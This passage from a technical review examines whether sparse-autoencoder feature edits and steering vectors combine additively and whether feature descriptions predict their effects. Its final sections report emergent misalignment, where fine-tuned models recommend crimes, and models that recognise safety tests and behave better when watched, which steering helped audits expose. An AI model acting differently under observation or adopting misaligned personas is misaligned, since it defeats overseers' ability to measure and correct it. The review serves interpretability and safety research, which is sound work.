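This is some of the best evidence that SAE features are more than arbitrary axes. However, the features may combine better partly because removing them is a milder edit than removing the mixed pieces that the rotations produce. Removing a feature always takes it from its current value to zero. Removing half of the mixed pieces typically leaves about a third of the original features either below zero or above their original value, which the model would not normally encounter. The study also did not compare the features with neurons or difference-in-means vectors, which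 are the alternatives an operator would consider.

Additivity was worse in earlier layers. For copying, facts and recipients, the residual at the earliest layer tested was between 0.11 and 0.28. It was lower at the last layer tested in eight of the nine cases, and in Mistral the residual for copying fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The rotated pieces showed the same trend, so some of the improvement comes from having fewer layers left that could make the result less additive. The poorer additivity in earlier layers is inconvenient for steering, which often takes place in the middle of a model.

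A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have features that combine poorly. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the additive formula predicted the wrong direction for an effect. The additivity residual had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with these mistakes. A developer who wants to combine edits would therefore have to test for additivity directly.

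### Combined steering

The results were much worse when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They used 16 features of Llama 3.1 8B that an earlier steering method, CorrSteer, had selected because their activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the published strengths, sampled 1,024 of the possible combinations and measured the model's accuracy with each combination on 1,400 questions. They fitted the formulas on half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

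| Test | Formula | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, average of 18 settings | Separate effects | – | 0.9782 |
| Removal, average of 18 settings | Separate effects and pairs | – | 0.9959 |
| Steering on MMLU-Pro | Separate effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Steering on MMLU-Pro | Separate effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The additive formula left almost two thirds of the variation in steering unexplained. Including pairs of features helped a good deal overall, but it made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry and fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the formula with pairs may have overfitted the combinations it was given.

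Combining more features also made prediction harder. In a smaller version of the steering test, the residual was 0.26 with six features and 0.79 with 20. For removal, the residual rose much less, from 0.046 to 0.087 when Gemma 3 1B compared numbers.

The removal and addition experiments also differed in layers and scoring, so they don't establish that the effects of removing features sum while those of adding features do not. The removals all took place at one layer. The 16 steering features belonged to 16 different layers between 12 and 30, so most of the edits acted on activations that earlier edits had already changed. As for scoring, a logit difference changes smoothly, whereas accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the model's top choice. Two edits that each bring the model halfway to the right answer might therefore leave accuracy unchanged separately but raise it together.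 Isolating the effect of adding features would require removing and adding the same features at the same layer and scoring both on the same scale.

### Why removal may combine better than addition

There are still good reasons to expect a difference. Let f be the measured behaviour as a function of the activation x, and let u and v be two changes to x. If f is smooth, their interaction is approximately

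f(x + u + v) − f(x + u) − f(x + v) + f(x) ≈ uᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Halving both changes roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. The residual compares squares, so it also falls to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues tried removing only half of each feature's value, and this lowered the residual in eight of nine settings.

Removal is also limited because it can only lower a feature to zero, a value the feature already has on many tokens in ordinary text. Steering has no such limit, and operators often choose strengths well above a feature's usual values. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that operators will need steering vectors to guide models towards behaviours that the models do not normally produce. This may take large changes to the activations, and interactions grow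 faster than separate effects as the changes get larger.

The neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) shows both effects. It stays at 0 when only one of two features rises from 0 to 1 but responds when both do. If both features start at 3, the neuron's value is 4.5. Lowering either feature by 1 then lowers the value by 1, and lowering both lowers it by 2, so the effects add. Removing features completely can cross the threshold, however. Removing either feature lowers the value by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 4.5 rather than 6. The effects of removal therefore don't add when features are redundant, as in the case where any two of three features are enough to maintain a comforting tone.

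A long vector can also outweigh a shorter one when the two are added. If one vector has length 10 and another at right angles to it has length 2, their sum points only about 11 degrees away from the first, so the second concept has little influence on the direction. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the lengths of steering vectors for different traits vary a lot between layers, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth. It therefore rotates the activation towards all the target directions jointly, which avoids making the activation longer. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would fix the imbalance, but their sum could still grow as more are added. Sixteen vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have a sum of length 4, so edits that are mild individually can be strong in combination.

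### A geometric case against large combinations

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that combined steering must eventually break down because features overlap. The argument starts from a dictionary of random directions in n dimensions. An operator adds several of them to get a vector z, and each of the other features then receives a small unintended reading. These readings average zero, and their typical size is

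‖z‖/√n

With 16 directions of length 1 at right angles to each other in 4,096 dimensions, the typical reading is 4/64, or about 0.06. Related features overlap more, which makes z longer. Zhou reports overlaps of about 0.15 among features for similar attributes. If every pair of the 16 overlapped by that much, the typical reading would rise to 0.11.

In a linear network, positive and negative errors would tend to cancel. A ReLU keeps the positive errors and sets the negative ones to zero, so the average becomes positive, at about 0.4 times the errors' typical size. Zhou calls this effect a ratchet and argues that it helps push the activation past a sharp threshold, beyond which combining more features inevitably activates unrelated ones. On this account, the number of features an operator can safely combine grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream.

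The point about ReLU is correct, but much of the rest is flawed. Zhou's proof that random variation in the overlap increases the average error treats the square root as a convex function. It is concave, so the variation lowers the average error. Another step replaces a factor of 1/n with 1/√n, which overstates the effect of overlap 64-fold in 4,096 dimensions. The formula for the threshold also has no solution when a dictionary has eight features per dimension, the ratio in Zhou's own experiment.

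That experiment used an SAE with 32,768 features for Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that takes both images and text. Zhou selected about 500 features for the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of objects in CLEVR, a dataset of artificial images. Zhou then added random sets of these features together, passed the sum through the SAE and measured how strongly other features responded. Zhou reports that unintended activity rose abruptly as the sets grew, and at smaller set sizes for CLEVR features than the theory predicts for random directions. Without a valid threshold, the comparison with the theory means little. Zhou also measured only which features became active, not whether the model's answers got worse. Later layers might well remove some of the interference, and Zhou suggests that MLP blocks do so. The result is a reason to be careful when combining related features, but it does not establish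 a limit on how many an operator can combine.

### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt presents stronger evidence against additivity in a November 2026 note. Many researchers assume that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their directions, and that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept. To test these assumptions, Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors to make chosen responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

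In one experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative sentiment. In the other experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steer towards their own task, but v₁ + v₂ steers towards a third task unrelated to either. Testing the vectors separately would not have revealed this.

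A few neurons are enough to show how strength can select a behaviour. The function

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and returns to zero from x = 3 onwards. If x is the strength of a steering vector, a behaviour that depends on this function appears only at medium strengths. Other neurons could respond to other ranges. In a space with thousands of dimensions, gradient descent has a great deal of freedom to find a direction that passes through four suitable regions in turn.

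The main objection to these experiments is that this freedom may let an optimised vector exploit the model's nonlinearity without corresponding to anything the model uses in ordinary text. For example, the 2024 forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports using optimisation to find 1,558 vectors at right angles to each other in a small Qwen model with 2,048 dimensions. Adding one of them made the model write code, even in reply to an unrelated question. The model is unlikely to have over a thousand separate concepts of writing code, so a direction can apparently produce a behaviour without being the model's own representation of it.

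*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested this more systematically with 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector represented its concept, breaking the vector down into SAE features should reveal the feature for that concept. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This supports the view that steering vectors are often not the model's own features, but it could also mean that the SAE's features are not the model's concepts, or that the features are labeled wrongly.

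Hewitt anticipates the objection and rejects it, arguing that there is no good reason to call SAE directions or differences between averages more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, and an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

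The comparison with random rotations suggests that natural directions could be defined as those whose effects combine most simply. SAE features did better than random mixtures by this standard, though sometimes only slightly. Neither study applied the standard to trained vectors such as Hewitt's, so this definition does not yet meet the challenge.

Hewitt's counterexamples are compatible with the small residuals that Ma and colleagues found. Hewitt showed that badly behaved vectors exist by searching for them, while Ma and colleagues measured typical combinations of features that were already active. Hewitt's result means that developers cannot guarantee two edits are safe together by testing them separately, but it does not show how often ordinary pairs of SAE features fail this way at ordinary steering strengths.

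### Modelling the interactions

If effects do not add, an operator can try to measure the interactions and include them in the prediction. A formula with pairs needs one constant, one number for each feature and one for each pair. For 20 possible edits, an operator would have to test at least 211 combinations to find all these numbers, compared with 20 if the effects added perfectly. Including pairs worked very well for removal, where the combination with the highest predicted score fell short of the best available result by at most 0.5% of the full range, compared with 2.7% using separate effects alone. The results for steering show that pairs are not always enough.

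Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, build interactions into the dictionary itself. They argue that an ordinary SAE cannot distinguish the brand Starbucks from a text that happens to mention both stars and coffee, unless it spends a separate feature on the brand. Their encoder is the same as before, but their decoder also has terms for products of feature values:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ≤ⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + (terms for groups of three)

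The vector aᵢ is the contribution of feature i alone, and bᵢⱼ is what features i and j add when both are active. Learning a separate vector for each of the more than 100 million pairs would be impractical, so the method builds these vectors from a few shared patterns. In GPT-2 Small, this increased the size of the SAE by about 3%.

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE versions of three SAE designs on four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Reconstruction error stayed about the same. Single features became better at identifying categories such as a text's language or a person's profession, raising F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 8 points on average. The gain was 11 to 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, so the improvement may not carry over to much larger models.

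The strength of an interaction term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often its two features were active on the same token, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features, so the terms did not simply record which features occur together. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched a concept that the two features would suggest together, and gave only 12% of them a score above 0.9.

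A drawback of this decoder for control is that the effect of changing a feature depends on which other features are active. Changing one feature in an ordinary SAE always moves the activation along the same direction, whereas removing "star" from a text about Starbucks in PolySAE also removes its interaction with "coffee". This may describe the model more faithfully, but the combined effect of several changes is no longer the sum of their separate effects, even at the layer where the operator makes them. The decoder also models only how features combine in the activation, not how later layers respond, and it is in those later layers that edits to an ordinary SAE interact.

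In the steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues took 27 compound concepts, added the two separate directions aᵢ + aⱼ in GPT-2 Small without the interaction terms, and checked how highly the model ranked the word for the compound. Compared with no steering, the rank improved in 230 of 324 cases and got worse in three. PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts. When prompted for a controversial cross-border pipeline and steered with "Canada" and "oil", the model produced Keystone XL with PolySAE and the Trans Mountain pipeline with the ordinary SAE. The team drew the concepts from interactions they had already selected as good examples, so the success rate for typical pairs is probably lower. The result suggests that training with interaction terms produces separate directions that work better when added together. Whether adding bᵢⱼ as well would improve the steering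 remains untested.

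## Tests of whether a feature's description predicts its effect

Control is interpretable only if a person can predict what an edit will do better with the feature's description than without it. Most descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature, and several studies have tested how well such descriptions predict its effects.

### How features get their descriptions

Language models have far too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually automate the work, much as Cunningham and colleagues did in 2023. A language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a feature, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to guess which new passages activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses.

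This procedure involves no edits to the model. The encoder vector wᵢ determines when feature i is active, whereas an edit changes the activation along the decoder direction dᵢ. If dᵢ were replaced with an unrelated vector, the feature would still be active on the same passages and get the same description and score, but steering with it would have a different effect.

Training prevents such a complete mismatch, because the decoder direction dᵢ has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature is active. But training constrains dᵢ only through the activations at one layer, not through how later layers respond to it. A feature that is active on the names of months can therefore make a model write the digits of years.

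### The 90-autoencoder study

If good descriptions made features easier to use, SAEs with more interpretable features would also be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of about 16,000 features each, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity.

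The researchers scored the interpretability of 1,000 features from each SAE, then steered with 100 of them using the AxBench procedure. Each feature's own description was the target concept, so the steering score partly tests whether strengthening a feature produces what its description suggests. The average scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. But an answer also scores 0 if it is incoherent or ignores the instruction, so low scores don't always mean the description was wrong.

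The team checked whether the more interpretable SAE in each pair also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it did not, adjusted for ties, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if interpretability and steering performance were unrelated.

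The correlation depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the negative figure could easily be due to chance. Because the study compared averages for whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether features with better descriptions are better for steering than others in the same SAE.

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect were obscuring the relationship, so they selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's next-token probabilities. They measured the change in

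C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens, and preferred features with the largest change in either direction. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported these average steering scores:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
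| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply only 13% to 41%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

A change in C shows that a feature has an effect but not what the effect is. Even the sign of the change is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a lower C as greater confidence, but C can rise when the model becomes more confident. For example, if the top three probabilities change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, C rises from 1.11 to 1.42. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign.

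After selection, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. In the earlier version, it was −0.069 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). This correlation is between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering score. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which left less room for a large percentage gain. The result is good evidence that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but weaker evidence that descriptions are useless for features that steer well.

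### Removing the same feature in many contexts

Researchers can also describe a feature by editing it and observing what changes. This works best if the edit has roughly the same effect each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* to test for this consistency. They used three SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts where it was active, removed it, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed.

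They then scaled each context's changes to a vector vᵢ of length 1 and calculated

agreement = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of contexts

Agreement is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. When agreement was low, the team looked for looser patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

They studied two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features take part in an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier phrase and repeating the word that followed it. The table counts the features with enough data to analyse:

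| Features | Number | One consistent direction | Effects in a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, Top-k SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features (about 0.2%) had one consistent effect. The pointer-like features had even less structure as a group, but they clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to give the right label for sets of words that the prompt had labeled arbitrarily. Removing nine features of the Top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average.

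These results are a stronger argument against steering with a fixed vector than against descriptions. A feature that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects will point in different directions. Someone who knew that the feature was for copying could still predict both effects. This requires a description of how the feature's effect depends on context, but most automatic descriptions only name a topic or a pattern in the text.

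The method may also underestimate how consistent features are. Scaling every effect to the same length gives tiny changes as much weight as large ones, so noise could hide a pattern. For 56% of the value-like features, none of the patterns fitted. Both runs in each comparison used the SAE's reconstruction without the residual, so the effects were measured in a slightly altered model.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

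In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (September 2026) asked whether the best direction for recognising a concept is also the best for changing it. They tested 15 tasks in ten models with up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence.

One method takes the difference between the average activations for the two words, as in a difference-in-means vector. These activations show whether a concept is present. Another method takes the difference between average gradients. For each word, the gradient measures how a small change to the activation just before it would affect the model's loss on that word, so it shows which change would make the model more likely to express the concept. Drechsel and Herbold compared these methods with using the SAE feature that best detected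 each concept.

The intervention score is the average of two changes in the probability of the target word, the rise when the concept is strengthened and the fall when it is weakened. Edits could lower a measure of general language modelling by at most 1%. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, with detection out of 100 and intervention in percentage points:

| Task | Difference in means: detection, intervention | Activation gradients: detection, intervention | SAE feature: detection, intervention |
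|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gendered word | 99.7, 37.6 | 100.0, 25.4 | 97.4, 29.7 |
| Naming a city's country | 99.9, 20.1 | 94.8, 33.3 | 83.2, 10.5 |
| Finding the value that goes with a key | 100.0, 17.5 | 97.0, 46.3 | 100.0, 2.3 |
| Identifying who received something | 100.0, 0.6 | 99.0, 40.6 | 99.7, 1.0 |

In the last two tasks, the SAE feature detected the concept almost perfectly but barely changed the answer. The difference-in-means vector had the same problem in the last task, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

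Across all models, activation values were best for detection and gradients were best for intervention. SAE features had the lowest average intervention score, at 5.0 percentage points. This is partly because the method chose features by their values at the target word, but an edit has to work before the model produces that word. Choosing features by their values just before the word raised the score to 7.5 points.

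The comparison favours gradients because they come from the same next-word probabilities that the intervention score measures. Drechsel and Herbold also didn't select SAE features by their effect on the output, although doing so greatly improved steering in other studies. The test doesn't show which direction works best over a whole answer, because it covers only the next word.

### Whether strengthening and weakening have opposite effects

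If a feature's description identifies a cause of some behaviour, strengthening the feature should increase the behaviour and weakening it should reduce it. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on features that were more active in either helpful or harmful responses. They strengthened and weakened these features in Llama 3.2 1B and asked GPT-4o whether the edited response was better than the original.

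Their own SAE learns from several layers. For each token, they multiply the activation at each layer by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which estimates how much that layer contributes to the prediction. The SAE then trains only on the activation with the highest score after normalisation. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the edited response:

| Edit | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | Top-k | Gated | ReLU |
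|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen helpful features | 62.5% | 46% | 26% | 44% | 38% |
| Weaken helpful features | 35.0% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 50% |
| Strengthen harmful features | 35.7% | 36% | 50% | 52% | 38% |
| Weaken harmful features | 62.9% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 46% |

Tests need to include both strengthening and weakening a feature, because almost any strong edit can make a response worse. With the Top-k SAE, weakening helpful features made responses worse, as expected, but strengthening them did even more harm. Subtracting one edit's rate from the other's removes the damage common to both. For helpful features, strengthening beat weakening by 27.5 points with ScopeSAE and 6 points with the gated SAE. With the other three, strengthening did worse than weakening.

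ScopeSAE is the only one of the five whose features worked as expected in all four conditions. Its features were also slightly easier to interpret, with an average rating of 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.15 for the Top-k SAE. This difference is small compared with the difference in steering, which again suggests that the clarity of a feature's description is a poor predictor of how well the feature can control the model.

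The baselines' percentages are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 comparisons each. With so few comparisons, chance alone would typically shift a rate by about 7 points, which makes many of the smaller differences uninformative. The test measured whether responses got better or worse overall, which is much less specific than most feature descriptions.

### A log of the feature chosen at each token

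Interpretable control also requires a record that someone can inspect afterwards. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network that steers a language model and leaves such a record. At each token, the network reads the residual stream at one layer, chooses one of about 16,000 SAE features and adds that feature's decoder direction to the stream. The strength of the edit is fixed for each task. The network learns from a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log shows which feature it chose at every token, so researchers can compare two runs that begin identically and find the token where a different choice led to a different answer.

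The improvements were mostly small. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 52.1% to 55.4%. In a separate comparison, forcing the model to answer A, B, C or D gave 55.2% accuracy, nearly the same as the 55.6% from the learned edits, so most of the gain came from correcting the format of the answers. Someone reading a log full of features related to the question's subject could easily misunderstand why accuracy rose.

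Comparisons with simpler ways of choosing features help show when the choices in the log matter. HarmBench consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the BBQ figures are for ambiguous questions only:

| Feature added | BBQ accuracy | HarmBench refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| Random | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| Most active | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| Chosen by the trained network | 65.9% | 49.1% |

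On BBQ, only the features chosen by the trained network helped. On HarmBench, random features produced about half of the improvement, so the meanings of the logged features probably explain little of it. The HarmBench result is also noisy, and the same classifier provided the reward during training and scored the final test.

The log accurately records the edits, but it doesn't show why the network selected each feature or why the model responded as it did. Cho and colleagues conclude that feature labels alone have limited predictive value. Editing several layers at once raised refusals on HarmBench to 87.1%, but it also made the log harder to interpret, because it was no longer clear which feature was responsible for a change.

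### AI agents that search for the right feature

AI agents can do much of the work of finding and testing features. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and asked them to find the best feature for each in a dictionary of 131,072 Gemma 2 9B features. The agents could write their own texts and see which features were active on them, but could not steer with a feature before submitting it.

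Good agents looked for counterexamples. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was active on sentences about cats but also on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", so it rejected the feature.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well each submitted feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, and how well it steered:

steering = 100 × (T − the higher of T₀ and Tᵣ) / 4

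T is the average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the steered answers. T₀ is the rating without steering, and Tᵣ is the rating with a random direction of the same length. Negative scores count as 0.

The best agent score for separating texts was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for experts' reference features. The best agent score for steering was only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice, scoring 88.8 compared with 85.0. Four other agents submitted features that produced no Portuguese on six sample prompts.

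The steering gap may reflect the information available to the agents more than their ability. They had to predict from activations alone which feature would steer well, while some of the reference features came from presets that people already used for steering. Tan and colleagues also limited the strength of the agents' features to avoid incoherent text, but kept the reference features at their original strengths. Agents that could test an edit before submitting a feature might do much better.

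### Descriptions compared with plain steering vectors

None of these studies tested whether people or agents predict an edit's effect better from a feature's description than from a plain steering vector. Wang and colleagues checked whether the described concept appeared after steering, but did not ask anyone to predict what else would change. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench chose features without predicting what the edits would do, and had no plain steering vectors for comparison.

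Marks and colleagues came closer with an experiment that removed features a person had judged irrelevant. But the person also saw which tokens each feature made more or less likely, so the experiment's success doesn't depend only on descriptions of the activating texts. The experiment also didn't include difference-in-means vectors.

Comparing features with difference-in-means vectors would be a demanding test, because a difference-in-means vector also has a description, namely the concept the operator used to choose the examples. Someone who knows that a vector came from polite and rude letters can guess that adding it will make the model more polite. A feature's description would have to support better predictions than the vector's does, for instance about side effects or contexts where the edit will fail.

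Duan used numerical measurements, without any descriptions, to predict how stable and contained an edit would be. In Llama 3.1 8B, those predictions still worked when the dictionary grew from about 32,000 to 128,000 features, although choosing features by them became less reliable. The predictions help an operator avoid unstable or poorly contained edits, but the operator can't tell from them what a particular edit will make the model do.

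## How developers have used feature interventions

Nearly all the uses of feature interventions that AI companies have published are research. Researchers edit a copy of a model to learn about it, observe what happens and discard the edit. Developers may also change features to control a product, but then they have to leave the edit on for every user. An edit that is good enough for research may have side effects that make it unfit for release.

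### Golden Gate Claude

The feature behind Golden Gate Claude came from the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures and text in other languages, and weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge.

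In May 2024, Anthropic gave the public access to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, then took it offline after 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement doesn't say how strongly the feature was turned up in the public version.

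Anthropic called its Golden Gate Bridge edit "precise" and "surgical", in contrast to a system prompt or fine-tuning. The edit changed the value of only one feature, but it affected behaviour very broadly, because the bridge came up in most replies whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration is better evidence that feature descriptions are accurate than that interventions have isolated effects. Researchers had labelled the feature from texts where it was active, and the label correctly predicted what would happen when they forced the feature on in unrelated conversations, though they had picked a feature with an unusually clear meaning.

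Less famous experiments in the same paper reveal more about how the model works. One feature was active on programming errors, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model correct code and set this feature to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also changed the prompt to invite another line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this result depended on details of the prompt.

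Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. Setting it to five times its maximum activation made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. These edits would not be useful in a programming assistant, but they are good evidence that the model uses the features when it processes code. Anthropic's later study of social bias was closer to a practical use, but the off-target effects were a serious concern.

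### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025 OpenAI used features to investigate a failure of training. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

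To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then searched for features that could cause the misbehaviour:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and compared each feature's average value.
2. They kept 1,000 features whose values had risen after fine-tuning.
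3. They added each feature's decoder direction at every token of the original model, and looked for features that made it misaligned.
4. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
5. They subtracted the same directions in the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment fell.

The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

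The team proposes that GPT-4o learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits. The steering results support this account because the features work in both directions. However, the team used the same prompts to choose the features and to measure their effects, so the effects of the chosen ten are probably somewhat overstated. The limit of 10% incoherent answers is reasonable for an experiment but much too high for a product. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same limit in steering tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

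OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined features whose values had fallen after fine-tuning. Researchers strengthened these features at every token, by 0.4 times the median length of the activations. Strengthening several of them made misaligned models behave well again, but weakening the same features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Misalignment therefore seems to involve losing helpful traits as well as gaining harmful ones, and a feature that can restore good behaviour may not be necessary for it.

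OpenAI's 2025 paper tested more fine-tuning as the repair, which requires no edit at run time, and did not propose leaving the steering on. After 35 training steps on correct code, about 120 examples, 0.1% of the model's answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice.

Features were more useful as a warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with as few as 5% bad examples, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A developer could monitor this feature during training without changing its value.

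The team found that they reached useful hypotheses faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they describe the case as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, another model could reliably detect it, and the fine-tuning was short enough for an SAE trained on the original model to remain usable.

Continuously suppressing a direction in a model can harm its capabilities, even when researchers know which direction to suppress. *Persona vectors* reports that steering against undesirable traits after fine-tuning reversed the personality changes but made the model less intelligent. It instead proposes steering towards the bad trait during training, loosely like a vaccine, so that the model doesn't acquire the trait itself. The developer can then remove the steering before release.

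### Steering in audits before release

Anthropic has used steering to make its safety tests more informative. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

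This is probably the clearest practical success for steering, because testing the unedited model had stopped giving useful results. The developers used the edited copy only to measure the released model more accurately. The 8% is harder to interpret. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. But strong steering can also disrupt a model's judgement, so the edit itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Comparing the result with those from steering along random directions of the same length helps to separate these explanations.

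Anthropic used similar steering in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Auditors took the model's activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched control prompt. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference at every layer, with a length of up to 0.1 times that of the average activation at the middle layer. The model's answers generally stayed coherent after changes of this size.

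They tried this on nine alignment tests. In six, the unedited model showed almost no sign of recognising that it was being tested. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced the signs of awareness, both in the model's words and in its activations.

These vectors came from contrasting prompts, not from an SAE dictionary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in the Sonnet 4.5 case, too, SAEs did no better than ordinary steering. The audits therefore support changing activations to test a model, but they don't show that SAE features are the best way to do it.

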